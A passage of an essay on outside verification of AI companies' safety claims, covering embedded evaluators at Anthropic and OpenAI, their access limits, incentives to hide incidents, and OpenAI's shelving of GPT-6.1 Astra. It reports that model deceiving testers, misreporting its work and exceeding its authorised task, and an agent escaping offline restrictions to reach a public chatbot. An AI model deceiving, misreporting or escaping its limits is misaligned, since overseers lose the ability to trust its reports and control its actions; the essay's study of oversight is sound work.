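Outsiders could check such figures if they could see the records behind them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised evaluators "employee-like access". Until then, outside testers often saw only a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught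 the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of work and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary. According to a CNBC report reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, it left open who would fund the evaluators and how much they would see. A company could keep this pledge by hiring a friendly auditor on a narrow contract.

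The contracts so far differ considerably. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives METR's terms at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four assessors: METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce. Apollo describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

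| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models and records from training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many past transcripts |
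| Publication | No company veto; narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | Redactions, whose effect Apollo can explain | Redactions, and no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and considers the assessors credible, but concludes that the pilots don't fulfil Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the pilots as supporting its commitments under the accord, which are less demanding. OpenAI told critics that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

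Money is less of a problem here than it was for the pollution auditors in Gujarat. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But both companies choose their own evaluators, whereas the Gujarat experiment assigned auditors at random. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's consent to evaluate it again. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce could lose that work by being difficult.

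Some critics think the teams are too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell, a security specialist, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Random sampling would make common faults easier to find. If 1% of a week's 100,000 flagged transcripts showed a serious problem, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. If only ten transcripts did, the chance would be 3%. Six people could therefore discover a widespread failure if they drew the sample themselves from complete records, but they would probably miss a rare one.

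### Talking to employees

Employees can tell evaluators where to look, but OpenAI restricts these conversations. Apollo may speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before discussing anything substantive with others. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, a workplace chat program.

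Such messages would be useful because, like a real firm's invoices, they are by-products of the work. They might become less useful once staff knew that assessors were reading them, because staff could move awkward subjects elsewhere, as the office manager in Arnold's story did.

In October OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni reports that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whichever account of the firings is right, that fear makes employees poor sources, even when the contract allows an interview.

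Companies also have honest reasons to limit access. Trade secrets are as valuable to a careful developer as to a careless one, so refusing to show a model's architecture reveals little about safety. Other terms of access come closer to meeting Spence's condition, because they do very little harm to a developer with nothing to hide but could badly embarrass one with something to hide. Transluce may publish what it asked to see, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo says OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

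Lawsuits give developers a reason to prevent incidents but also to hide them. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If a company loses 10 by reporting an incident and 40 by being caught hiding it, reporting is the better choice only when the chance of discovery is above 25%. Embedded evaluators can raise that chance, provided they can examine more than what the company directs them to.

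### Promises to stop

Developers can also promise restraint, but such promises are easy to make and often contain exceptions for situations in which they would be hard to keep. In a 2025 update to its safety framework, OpenAI wrote that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI itself would judge whether the rival's safeguards were comparable.

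Anthropic has argued that a pause by one developer alone would only change who leads. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes Anthropic's alternative, a verifiable global mechanism that would let developers in several countries slow down or pause together. The argument may well be right, because a cautious company that falls behind loses influence over how others develop AI. But a careless company would make the same argument, so outsiders can't use it to tell the two apart. Verification would help because each company could check whether the others had kept to the agreement.

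### Is a shelved model evidence of caution?

Giving up revenue for safety seems to be better evidence of a company's commitment to safety than a promise. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that in internal tests the model deceived more than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task.

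The decision is hard to fake only if a company indifferent to public safety would have released the model. Suppose a release would bring in 10 but lose the company 7 through complaints, accidents and lawsuits. An indifferent company gains 3 by going ahead, so it would shelve the model only if looking cautious were worth more than 3. If the losses came to 11, it would shelve the model without any credit for caution. Outsiders do not know these numbers, but there are several reasons to think that OpenAI gave up less than it seems:

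- A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off in which OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its limits.
- OpenAI had other models to sell. It had unveiled GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and added two more GPT-6 models the week before, and a spokesperson said others would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.
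- It was under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says that state attorneys general had already secured commitments from OpenAI about safety decisions of this kind, so another incident could have had legal consequences.

None of this shows that OpenAI acted cynically. It made the announcement a day before its annual developer conference, where it had previously unveiled products, and it admitted to deceptive behaviour that outsiders could not easily have discovered. A cautious company would have done the same, but a merely prudent one might well have too, so the decision is probably weak evidence of caution.

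OpenAI's pause in training that month may have set it back more. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to work offline got round its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had further precautions in place. Such a pause delays future models as well as current ones, and a poor product cannot explain it. But a company that feared liability for another escape might also have paused, and OpenAI itself decided when the precautions were sufficient.

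Evaluators with access to computing records could confirm that training had stopped, and for how long. Checking whether a shelved model was good enough to sell would be harder. Transluce could not publish results from such a model under its present terms, because a model that OpenAI never releases remains internal.
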